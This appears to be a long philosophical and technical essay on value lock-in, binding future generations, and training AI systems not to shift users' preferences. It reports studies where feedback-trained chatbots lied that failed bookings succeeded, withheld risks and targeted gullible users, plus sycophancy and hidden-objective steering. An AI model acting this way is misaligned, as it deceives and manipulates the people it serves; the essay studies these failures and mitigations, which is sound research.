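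The critic is right that an accidental origin does not by itself discredit a value. A woman may oppose cruelty because her grandmother did, but she can also point to the suffering it causes. The origin matters more when someone has no other defence of the value. If a man learns that he despises migrants because a newspaper owner wanted to sell more papers, and he can find no other reason for his contempt, he should reconsider it. Worley's comparison with racists is troubling because the racists are ignoring evidence, but a person who spends time with generous friends to stay generous need not do that.

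The usual reason for preserving one's values is that a changed self would do less to promote them. Another participant observed that this reason is weak for ordinary people, whose future selves control very little. It is stronger for AI systems with a large influence on the future, but that influence also makes preserving a bad value more dangerous. A prejudice that might have died with someone's grandmother may persist if engineers build it into powerful machines.

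### Was earlier influence any better?

The comparison with human influence is hard to dismiss, since people spread Nazism without AI. Those who fear AI more than human persuaders usually reply that older influences were slow and came from many sources, whereas a single AI system could push quickly toward one goal.

The number of sources might matter because influences from different sources can partly cancel out. Suppose a hundred influences each push a person one unit along some scale. If each is equally likely to push either way, independently of the others, the typical shift is about 10 units, the square root of 100. If one system makes all hundred pushes in the same direction, the shift is 100 units.

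This protection disappears if the sources agree. Nussbaum writes about Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself and left her to support the children and do all the housework. She learned both at work and in her marriage to expect less than a man, and she protested against neither. Different AI systems may also agree, as the chatbots tested by Rahman and colleagues did.

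Slow influence gives people more time to object, but they may also be less likely to notice it. In a separate exchange with Worley, a San Francisco Bay Area resident reported feeling less frustrated by extreme inequality after seeing it every day. They described gradually getting used to it and had not reasoned their way to a new view. Worley suggested that their values had probably survived, since the change still worried them. That may be right for now, but the worry could fade too.

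The remaining difference is that an AI system can test what works on each person and adjust. So far, experiments have found that tailoring arguments to individuals makes them only slightly more persuasive, so the case for treating AI as worse than earlier propaganda depends mostly on what future systems will be able to do. But people would have good reason to limit AI manipulation even if it were only as bad as past propaganda.

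### Which date's values?

The practical claim is a bigger problem for early commitment. Going back to the values of 2010 would remove much of the influence of social media feeds, but in 2010 most of the countries that now allow same-sex marriage did not. Whoever picked the date would also have to use their present values to decide which later changes were progress and which were damage. Designers of formal models of AI's effect on preferences face a similar choice, because those models also need a baseline.

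Keeping only values that people have shared across many periods would avoid relying on a single date. Those values would probably include objections to murder and theft. But for most of recorded history, they would also have included the subordination of women, because the pressure behind that value was just as old and widespread.

The choice of date is harder if public reasoning has already declined, because a commitment made today would come after part of the damage. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Dai described severe backsliding already under way. Dai reported that personal attacks had become normal in local policy discussions and that people gave arguments more or less weight depending on the speaker's race and sex. Dai suspected that new technology, including cable news and social media, had unintentionally disrupted older standards. People might later shield their thinking from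 further disruption, but they would start from standards that had already declined and might never recover.

Dai's evidence is mostly personal observation, and Dai also doubted the earlier standards. If Dai is right, how this affects the case for commitment depends on whether public reasoning can recover. In the earlier example, waiting was better as long as the risk of corruption stayed below a limit of 20%. Suppose past damage has lowered the worth of present values from 0.6 to 0.5. If another decade of thought could still raise them to 0.75, the limit would rise to about 33%, which favours waiting. If damaged reasoning could raise them only to 0.6, the limit would fall to about 17%.

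### Repairing inherited values

People can improve the values they inherit if they can still reflect on them. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years and seems to have thought abuse was something women had to put up with. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and proposes that people's own appraisal can show which ones are worth keeping.

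But upbringing can also shape how a person judges her own desires. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has learned to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. If she reflects and sides with that wish, she will suppress the one desire her upbringing failed to control. She may need to meet women who live differently before she can see her reluctance as reasonable.

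The women in Andhra Pradesh also had outside help, and Nussbaum expects critics to call such work brainwashing. Khader answers that public institutions should begin with only a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, she admits that this is difficult when someone really does not want to flourish. Still, this approach lets people argue back, unlike a hidden campaign.

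The objection defeats the claim that early commitment would protect people's authentic values, because nobody can identify values that earlier pressure left untouched, but it does not refute the more modest claim that people should limit new harm. A man whose newspaper has already misled him about migrants can still object when a chatbot tries to do the same, and he can stop it without freezing his current values.

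## Whether fixing values early manipulates future generations

A man who stops a chatbot from misleading him about migrants protects himself. If he helps commit his whole society to a set of values, he also decides for people not yet born, who cannot agree or object. How much this matters depends on how long the commitment could last. One that people could drop after twenty years would do their grandchildren little harm, but one that held for a million years might bind most of the people who will ever live.

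### How values could last a million years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could pursue almost any values for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They do not argue that this is likely. The institution would have to store its founders' values accurately, keep acting on them, and survive anything that might destroy it.

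Writing preserves too little of what people think. Nobody can work out, for example, what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. Advanced AI could preserve a whole mind instead, perhaps that of an AI system that had questioned an institution's founders about hundreds of hard cases, and later officials could consult it. Digital copies also need not decay. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of an error in a given bit between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, that value is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five copies about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart.

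Keeping an institution loyal to the stored values is harder. Human officials have ambitions of their own, so AI systems would have to replace them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem would be easier than usual here, because systems about as capable as people would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban its competitors and so have time to run slow, expensive safety checks.

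Even a loyal system might change its goals as it learned, so for difficult decisions the institution could restart the stored original version, give several copies the arguments in different orders, and compare their verdicts. If an argument regularly made its systems doubt the founding values, the institution could keep that argument away from them. It could even stop all philosophical inquiry. Even incoherent values might then survive, because nobody would be looking for the flaw.

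Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption. Asteroid impacts and large eruptions threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared. The institution could also assign an AI system to watch each of its human opponents. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall.

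They consider the storage and defence steps solid but are less sure about loyalty, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. Loyalty is probably the weakest step in the plan. Some part of the institution has to recognise dangerous arguments to keep them out, and a filter simple enough to be immune to an argument may also be too simple to recognise it. They are most confident about an institution that is willing to give up economic growth and new technology, because new questions would rarely come up in a world that never changes.

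### Ruling from the grave

People who commit to values early can be accused of doing to their descendants what they fear AI will do to them. C. S. Lewis made a similar charge in "The Abolition of Man" (1943). He argued that humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including earlier generations over later ones. Each generation shapes its children, but it also limits its parents' power by rebelling against them. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines were.

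Lewis knew that teachers had always tried to shape children, but he thought the new shapers would differ in two ways. They would succeed, whereas children had resisted most earlier schemes. They would also choose which morality to produce, whereas earlier teachers passed on a morality they believed applied to themselves too.

Lewis only partly supports the case against commitment. He believed that all value judgments come from a core of traditional morality found in many civilisations, and that people can develop it only from within. On his view, someone who commits to a ban on murder because they think murder is truly wrong is handing down a morality rather than inventing one. But their sincerity does not reduce their power over later generations. Roman parents who believed in slavery also passed on a morality they accepted themselves, and later generations were lucky that those parents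 could not make it permanent.

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson objected to any permanent law, good or bad. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not control how it is used after they die. From a French table of mortality, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time, because most of the people who had made it would be dead. Under this rule, the authority of an institution that lasted a million years would expire more than 50,000 times.

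Thomas Paine took the same side against Edmund Burke, who had cited an English Parliament's promise of obedience on behalf of its descendants "for ever". In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of all tyrannies. He noted that English law did not let a parent control even one child past 21, and asked what right a parliament could have to control everyone's descendants.

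In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the living also inherit what the dead have built. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion benefits people not yet born, so it is fair to ask them to help repay it, provided they do not owe more than they received. Someone could defend a commitment to values in the same way, if it protected later people from tyranny while limiting their freedom only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because a debt and its benefit can both be measured in money, whereas a value that its founders consider a gift may seem a burden to the people who inherit it. Those people would need some way to refuse it.

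Madison also thought that people who do not object to inherited laws have tacitly agreed to them. That is reasonable where they could object, but if an institution has kept every contrary argument from them since childhood, their silence is weak evidence of what they would accept.

### Can anyone manipulate people who do not exist yet?

Most accounts of manipulation describe interference with someone's reasoning or choices. People who have not been born have neither, and they have no earlier values to corrupt. A defender of committing to values early could conclude that it makes no sense to call this manipulation, since every generation has to start with values that somebody gave it.

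An act can wrong people born after it. Someone who buries a landmine may injure a child born ten years later. Founders could likewise set up a system that manipulates children once they are born.

Suppose the people of 2040 commit their country to the view that family loyalty comes before everything else, and Lena is born there in 2150. In one version, her teachers explain this view, give the reasons for it and let her read its critics. In another, an AI tutor teaches it and hides every argument against it from her. In a third, Lena may read and say what she likes, but AI systems enforce the laws of 2040 whatever the voters want.

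The first version is ordinary upbringing. The second is manipulation according to several theories, including those that object to hidden influence, and it would be just as wrong even if the founders were right about family loyalty. The third is closer to coercion, because nobody has tricked Lena and she knows exactly what she disagrees with, but she can do nothing about it.

The third version may be the most likely kind of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that past dictatorships suppressed ideas because their own soldiers and officials might come to believe them. A government that relied on loyal AI systems would have much less reason to care what its people thought. Some of the worst commitments could therefore be kept without manipulating anyone. The more serious objection to them is that the government could ignore what people think, and a founder's promise never to influence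 anyone's mind doesn't address that.

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, explains why the first version differs from the others. He was writing about parents who might choose their children's genetic traits. When parents raise a child to love music, they speak to the child and have reasons, even if the child is too young to understand them. A teenager can later dispute those reasons and break away. The child can't dispute a gene chosen to produce musical talent in this way, and Habermas calls it a "mute" fact that nobody can answer. The child also can never change places with the parent and become the designer. Habermas thinks people can treat one another as equals only if no one's dependence on another person is irreversible.

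Habermas admits that many designed children might be happy with their parents' choice or indifferent to it, but he worries about those who object, because they would have no way to revise it. Values raise the same problem. Even if Lena's neighbours all shared the founders' devotion to family, the arrangement would still wrong Lena if she alone rejected it and had no way to argue for a change. Similarly, Habermas argues that cultures can last in complex societies only by convincing new generations "who can also say no".

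He does allow parents to prevent extreme suffering, because they can assume that the child would agree. The same exception could justify an early commitment to ban slavery or weapons that could destroy civilisation. But assumed consent is easy to abuse. A Roman senator might have assumed that his descendants would agree to slavery, and been right about those who expected to own slaves. Assuming consent is safer if the people who would be worst off under the rule would also agree to it, and slaves would not have agreed to slavery.

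### Hard to amend and impossible to amend

Constitutions are the closest existing practice to early commitment. Many writers have compared them to the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes an early example of the comparison from the philosopher Spinoza, who noted that Ulysses later thanked the crew for ignoring his orders to untie him. On this view, a people that makes its constitution hard to change protects itself from its own foreseeable mistakes.

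Elster came to doubt the comparison, partly because the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip told him that in politics people only ever try to bind others. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009), Elster asked whether legislatures that write constitutions restrain themselves or restrain others to gain more freedom of action. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds that Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he gave the order, whereas a people has no single will before it has a constitution.

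The comparison with Ulysses is even weaker across generations because, as Tremmel observes in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts*, "the people" does not consist of the same people from one generation to the next. Ulysses chose to be tied up, and only until his ship had passed the island. Someone born in 2150 under a commitment made in 2040 would be bound for life because other people had feared manipulation. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how a government can rest on the consent of the governed if an earlier convention has pre-empted that consent.

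Part of the answer depends on whether later people can change the rules. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, a majority may have to wait, but it can still succeed by persuading more people. If the constitution forbids the amendment altogether, persuasion can't change the rule. Germany's constitution protects human dignity in this way. The United States Constitution once protected the slave trade in the same way, by ruling out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. That protection had an end date, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could.

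Jefferson did not think the power to repeal laws was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. He considered a law that expires safer than one that people have to repeal. Madison feared that regular expiry would encourage factions, leave gaps in government and make property rights insecure. Both warnings apply to values. A rule that people can legally amend may still be permanent in practice. But a ban on torture that lapsed every 19 years would give torturers a regular opportunity.

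Until now, even "unamendable" clauses have not been permanent. If the ban on amendment does not protect itself, a legislature can repeal the ban and then the clause. If that fails, people can write a new constitution or stage a revolution, and soldiers can refuse to stop them. AI enforcement could remove these last options. A clause that is hard to change today might become impossible to change once enforcing it no longer depends on persuading people, so constitutional history is too reassuring a guide to what a permanent clause would do.

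### If nobody commits

People who refuse to commit to values early also affect their descendants. If nobody protects any values, later generations will inherit whichever ones become dominant, perhaps because they were easy to spread or because a ruthless group had the best AI. Similarly, if parents teach a child nothing about right and wrong, the child will be influenced by whoever teaches them first.

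Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has a fixed chance every year of falling into a permanent state, it will almost certainly end up in one. If that chance were, for illustration, one in a thousand, the society would have a 37% chance of avoiding one for a thousand years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for ten thousand. They therefore think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over permanently.

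This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing is neutral, but it does not make committing and refusing equivalent. Later people can still change the values they inherit unless somebody has locked them in. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of lock-in never falls, though a society could lower it by making lock-in harder. The reply best supports protecting later people's power to choose. Even Paine's principle that every generation must be free requires this protection, because it implies that no generation may enslave the next, and at least that limit has to outlast the people who set it.

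### Leaving no fingerprints

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares tries to protect the future while leaving it open. He expects that a small group may have to use powerful AI to stop others from destroying the world with it. He agrees with critics that this group should not control the future. He wants it to end the immediate danger and then give up control, so that the future can be good "on its own terms". No company, nation or generation would build its moral opinions into the future, as the Romans would have done if they had locked in theirs.

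One commenter objected that the future has no terms of its own, because a period of history cannot care about anything. The commenter also argued that no procedure for developing values is neutral, which is similar to Carlsmith's argument about idealised reflection. They thought this lack of neutrality was acceptable as long as people admitted that they were using their own values to choose a procedure.

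A defender of Soares compared morality to the rules of chess, which two players can discuss and be mistaken about even though the rules are not part of nature. On this view, people who reflect carefully will largely agree that slavery is wrong, though they may never agree on whether chocolate or vanilla ice cream is better. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because chess players can look up the rules, while people who disagree about morality also disagree about how to settle the question.

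The commenter is right that Soares cannot avoid influencing later generations. Suppose a thoughtful Roman wanted to leave moral questions open and fixed only one rule, that the citizens' assembly would always decide them. That rule would have excluded women and slaves from every later debate, including the debate about whether to exclude them. The Roman would have done much less harm by letting later generations change who belonged to the assembly and ensuring that people outside it could be heard.

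## Training AI to avoid changing people's preferences

People could constrain AI systems instead of binding later generations, by training the systems not to change their users' preferences. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but most of their work studies preferences, such as which video someone will pick next, rather than lasting values.

### How influence pays

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a score, such as one point per click for a recommender. A system that collects reward over a long period can raise its total by finding things a person already likes. It can also raise it by changing the person to like things that are easier to supply, and the total doesn't show which method the system used.

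*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first round loses the system 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later round earns 100. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, showing him the theories matches that score after two rounds and beats it from the third. The system therefore has an incentive to change Bob even if nobody gives it that goal.

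A more general proof covers cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change becomes the best strategy over a long enough period.

No single planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would also count the clicks from a misleading headline without accounting for the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

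### Models trained on their users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error.

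One of their settings resembles Bob's case. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the chatbot also learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treat the rest properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the problem. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip.

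No real people took part in the study, and Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback was not typical. They argue that it only has to resemble the feedback of a small minority of users, because the model could find those users by itself.

Companies have since trained chatbots on feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's models partly to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts users could attach to a chatbot's messages. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and models trained too much on hearts began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

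OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but Bob's example suggests that it could also reward slower kinds of influence.

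These cases show that training on approval changes how real products behave, but not that it changes users' preferences, which neither company reported measuring. A chatbot can steer real people's choices if someone tells it to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful.

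Recommender developers may see less of a problem. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns directly from users' behaviour. In live tests, this method raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% when a separate model predicted what users would like. The report recommends using real feedback to protect against reward hacking, because such feedback directly reflects "real user preferences". But if a recommender can change those preferences, the feedback will reflect the changed preferences.

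### Penalising the shift

Developers can penalise a model's bad habits as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method for finding such habits during training and adding a penalty for each. In counselling and creative writing, it produced better answers than training on predicted human preferences alone. But it can penalise a habit only after the model has begun to learn it.

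Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to anticipate the damage before anyone uses the system. Their method has four steps:

1. **Estimate how preferences move.** A recommender's records contain what it offered and what people chose. The method assumes a known rule linking preferences to choices, under which people usually pick what suits them but sometimes don't. A model then learns to infer, from each person's history, the preferences that would make their next choice likely.
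2. **Predict preferences under a new policy.** A policy is a rule for deciding what to show. The model simulates what the new policy would offer, guesses what the person would choose, adds that guess to their history and repeats the process.
3. **Compare the result with a safe baseline.** One baseline is the person's initial preferences. Another is the course their preferences would take if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers call "natural" shifts. The comparison asks how much the person would have valued the same items if their preferences had followed the baseline.
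4. **Penalise the difference.** The training score adds together the value of the chosen items by the person's current preferences, by their initial preferences and by their natural ones. A recommender that teaches people to love what they would otherwise have disliked gains on the first measure and loses on the others.

The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Their preferences started close together. Users' choices were more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could score higher by shifting their preferences there. The table shows the value of what users chose, measured by each set of preferences. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

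| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement and drove users into one region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had a slightly negative value. The penalty raised that value to 6.21. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The penalised system also earned about 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

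Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised one still scored higher, at 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model had put the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company relying on that model could have identified the worse recommender but would have underestimated how bad it was.

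Real people would be harder to model than points on a circle, since their preferences also depend on what they believe about the world. The researchers chose a setting that rewards manipulation. They also acknowledge that the "preferences" in their model explain a person's choices in the moment but do not capture long-term preferences well.

### The manipulator and the teacher

A small example shows how the size of a penalty affects the choice between two policies. Policy A earns 10 points and shifts users' preferences by 0.05 on some scale. Policy B earns 14 and shifts them by 0.40. Without either policy, they would have shifted by 0.10. If the penalty is a weight *w* times the distance from this baseline, A is 0.05 away and B is 0.30 away, so their scores are

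A: 10 − 0.05*w*

B: 14 − 0.30*w*

A wins when 0.25*w* > 4, so the weight must be above 16. For example, B leads 11 to 9.5 at a weight of 10, but A leads 9 to 8 at a weight of 20.

Policy A also receives a small penalty, because it changed people's preferences less than they would have changed anyway. This is sensible, since a system that keeps preferences from changing is also interfering with people. But the result depends on the baseline. If the company measured from users' initial preferences, so that any change counted against a policy, A would win at any weight above about 11.4.

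Now suppose B is a good teacher. Her pupils used to care only about their marks, and the shift of 0.40 measures how much they have come to love history. Her points, shift and baseline are the same as the manipulator's, so she gets the same penalty of 6 points at a weight of 20, and the company would also choose A over her. If the company lowered the weight enough to choose her, it would choose the manipulator over A too.

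Measuring the shift more precisely would not help, because the measurement does not capture how each policy caused it. The manipulator may have lied and exploited people's loneliness, while the teacher offered good books and patient answers.

### Whose judgment should count?

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues generalizes the problem. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions and one fixed reward function, which scores what happens. Their version adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The same evening of conspiracy videos therefore scores −100 under the old Bob's reward function and 100 under the new Bob's.

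"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions should count, and the paper compares eight ways of deciding.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or pursue them after they make the person miserable |
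| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Cannot aim to improve on that course, and may still push people off it |
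| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves the natural course unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

They argue that current methods resemble the riskier entries. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time are closest to real-time reward. Chatbot training in which people rate finished answers resembles final reward, because a persuasive answer can change the rater's judgment before they rate it.

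Initial reward is the closest of the eight objectives to fixing a person's values, but it can still give a system a reason to manipulate them. The system gains nothing by giving Bob new standards, because it is always judged by his original ones. However, if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and he later lost interest, the best strategy would be to draw him back in. Retraining on his latest views might not help, because by then he might be asking for more conspiracy theories.

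Training an AI to maximize initial reward, which is judged by a person's original preferences, can also lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He then hates the life and, by his new preferences, would score it −10 at every step. The AI keeps him at it because he would have approved before his preferences changed.

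ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that could not be better for one self without being worse for another. This protects Bob, because only inaction meets the condition in his case. But it could also stop a history teacher from teaching, if one possible version of her pupil would always rather have watched cartoons.

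Each objective therefore either permits some bad influence or rules out too much. The examples are tiny, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they would. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a different story about Bob in which the influence seems desirable. The teacher and the manipulator likewise share the same numbers, so an objective that uses only those numbers has to treat them alike. A designer must therefore add a judgment about which influence is legitimate.

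Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. They also suggest including people's preferences about how they change directly in the model, which it does not yet allow.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up that suggestion in *Constructive Alignment*, which they presented at a workshop in January 2026 and posted online in July. They think AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, so designers should limit the influence rather than try to eliminate it. Their system is designed to improve a person's well-being using only policies that meet certain conditions.

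The condition closest to a penalty is "bounded influence". It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a reference policy. If Δ*ₜ* is the gap between them at step *t*, the policy must satisfy

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₜ* + … ≤ the total budget, and Δ*ₜ* ≤ the cap at every step.

Extra engagement can offset a penalty, but it cannot make up for exceeding a limit. If the limit were 0.20, policy B's gap of 0.30 would rule it out even if it scored a thousand points.

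The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. The cap limits the size of the gap, so even a slow change will eventually reach it, though they describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. The total also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the history teacher's pupils moved 0.30 from the baseline in the first lesson and stayed there, a budget of 2 would run out at the seventh step. The rule therefore most restricts lasting changes, which are usually the kind teachers hope for.

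Comparing expected preferences could also hide some influence. If a designer applied the rule to a whole population, a system could push half its users one way and the other half equally far the other way without changing the average. It would appear to have had no influence even though it had divided society.

The four other conditions look at how people change as well as how far:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. An assistant should not encourage someone to earn more for their family by working so much that they never see them.
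- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person regrets the result, judged by their preferences at the end.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** favours keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Epistemic integrity is the most useful added condition, because it would rule out a manipulator who relies on falsehoods but allow an honest teacher. Reflective endorsement is weaker, since a manipulator can produce the approval it requires. But a policy has to meet all the conditions, so a teacher who meets these four can still fail the bounded influence condition.

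Kanwal and Tran propose changing the reference policy. In education, they suggest that the AI could be compared with a human tutor. If a good human tutor would have shifted the pupils by 0.35, policy B is 0.05 from the baseline and A is 0.30 away, so B scores higher than A in the earlier example at any weight. The same change would favor the manipulative policy if the company chose a skilled human advertiser as its reference. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose the baseline, set the limits and measure preferences, and they report no experiments.

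### Taking away the motive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to remove the reward for changing people instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately altering it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. During training, designers calculate the reward an action would get if the delicate part had followed a default course, so the AI gets no reward for altering it.

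The simplest example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point because the ice cream is nearly gone by the time the agent arrives. The short route would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river. A path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still use the short route, because the objective removes its incentive to harm the person but gives it no incentive to help.

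This method counts only the points each policy would have earned from users whose preferences had followed the default course. Suppose B earned 14 points but would have earned only 9 from those users, while A would still have earned 10. B's other 5 points came from changing people, so they don't count, and A wins without any penalty for shifting preferences. If B's content is better and would have earned 14 from those users too, B wins despite the shift of 0.40. Similarly, a teacher still gets credit for lessons that pupils would have enjoyed anyway. But if the whole purpose of the lessons is to make pupils love history, success earns nothing, so the objective gives an AI tutor no reason to try.

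Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

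They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But this stability could fail if the content someone finds most interesting also radicalises them. Much of the accidental corruption Dai fears would be a failure of this kind, so a path-specific objective could prevent much manipulation and still leave people with worse values.

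When an AI acts over more than one step, designers cannot determine from experiments alone how much of its reward came through changes in people's preferences. They also need a simulation or further assumptions, and they must again choose the default course.

### Who sets the baseline?

Except for some of the simplest objectives, all these methods need an account of how people would have changed otherwise, and there is no record of untouched values to base it on. Even a random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever people have uploaded. If half the videos on a site promoted gambling, users' "natural" preferences under a random feed would include more gambling.

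The developer would probably choose both the baseline and the weight, and a company benefits from a baseline that makes its product look harmless, such as the previous version of its own feed. If each update could move users 0.05 further than the last, ten updates could move them 0.50, more than policy B did, and every update would pass. An outside body could forbid moving the baseline this way, but it would then have to decide how much change to expect from ordinary life.

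Whether a strict penalty fixes people's values through software depends largely on the baseline. If designers measure change from people's initial preferences and weight the penalty very heavily, the system has almost no reason to do anything except keep people as they are. It may also have a reason to reverse changes that other people caused. If a friend talked Bob out of his conspiracy theories, Bob would move further from his initial preferences, and the system could reduce its penalty by talking him back into the theories. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2022 that nobody should want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

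A moving baseline avoids this, because it lets people's values develop along the expected course. But a very strict penalty would still stop any AI system from making someone kinder than predicted. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a related problem with using no intervention as the baseline, since leaving people's existing preferences alone may preserve the harm when those preferences involve discrimination or addiction.

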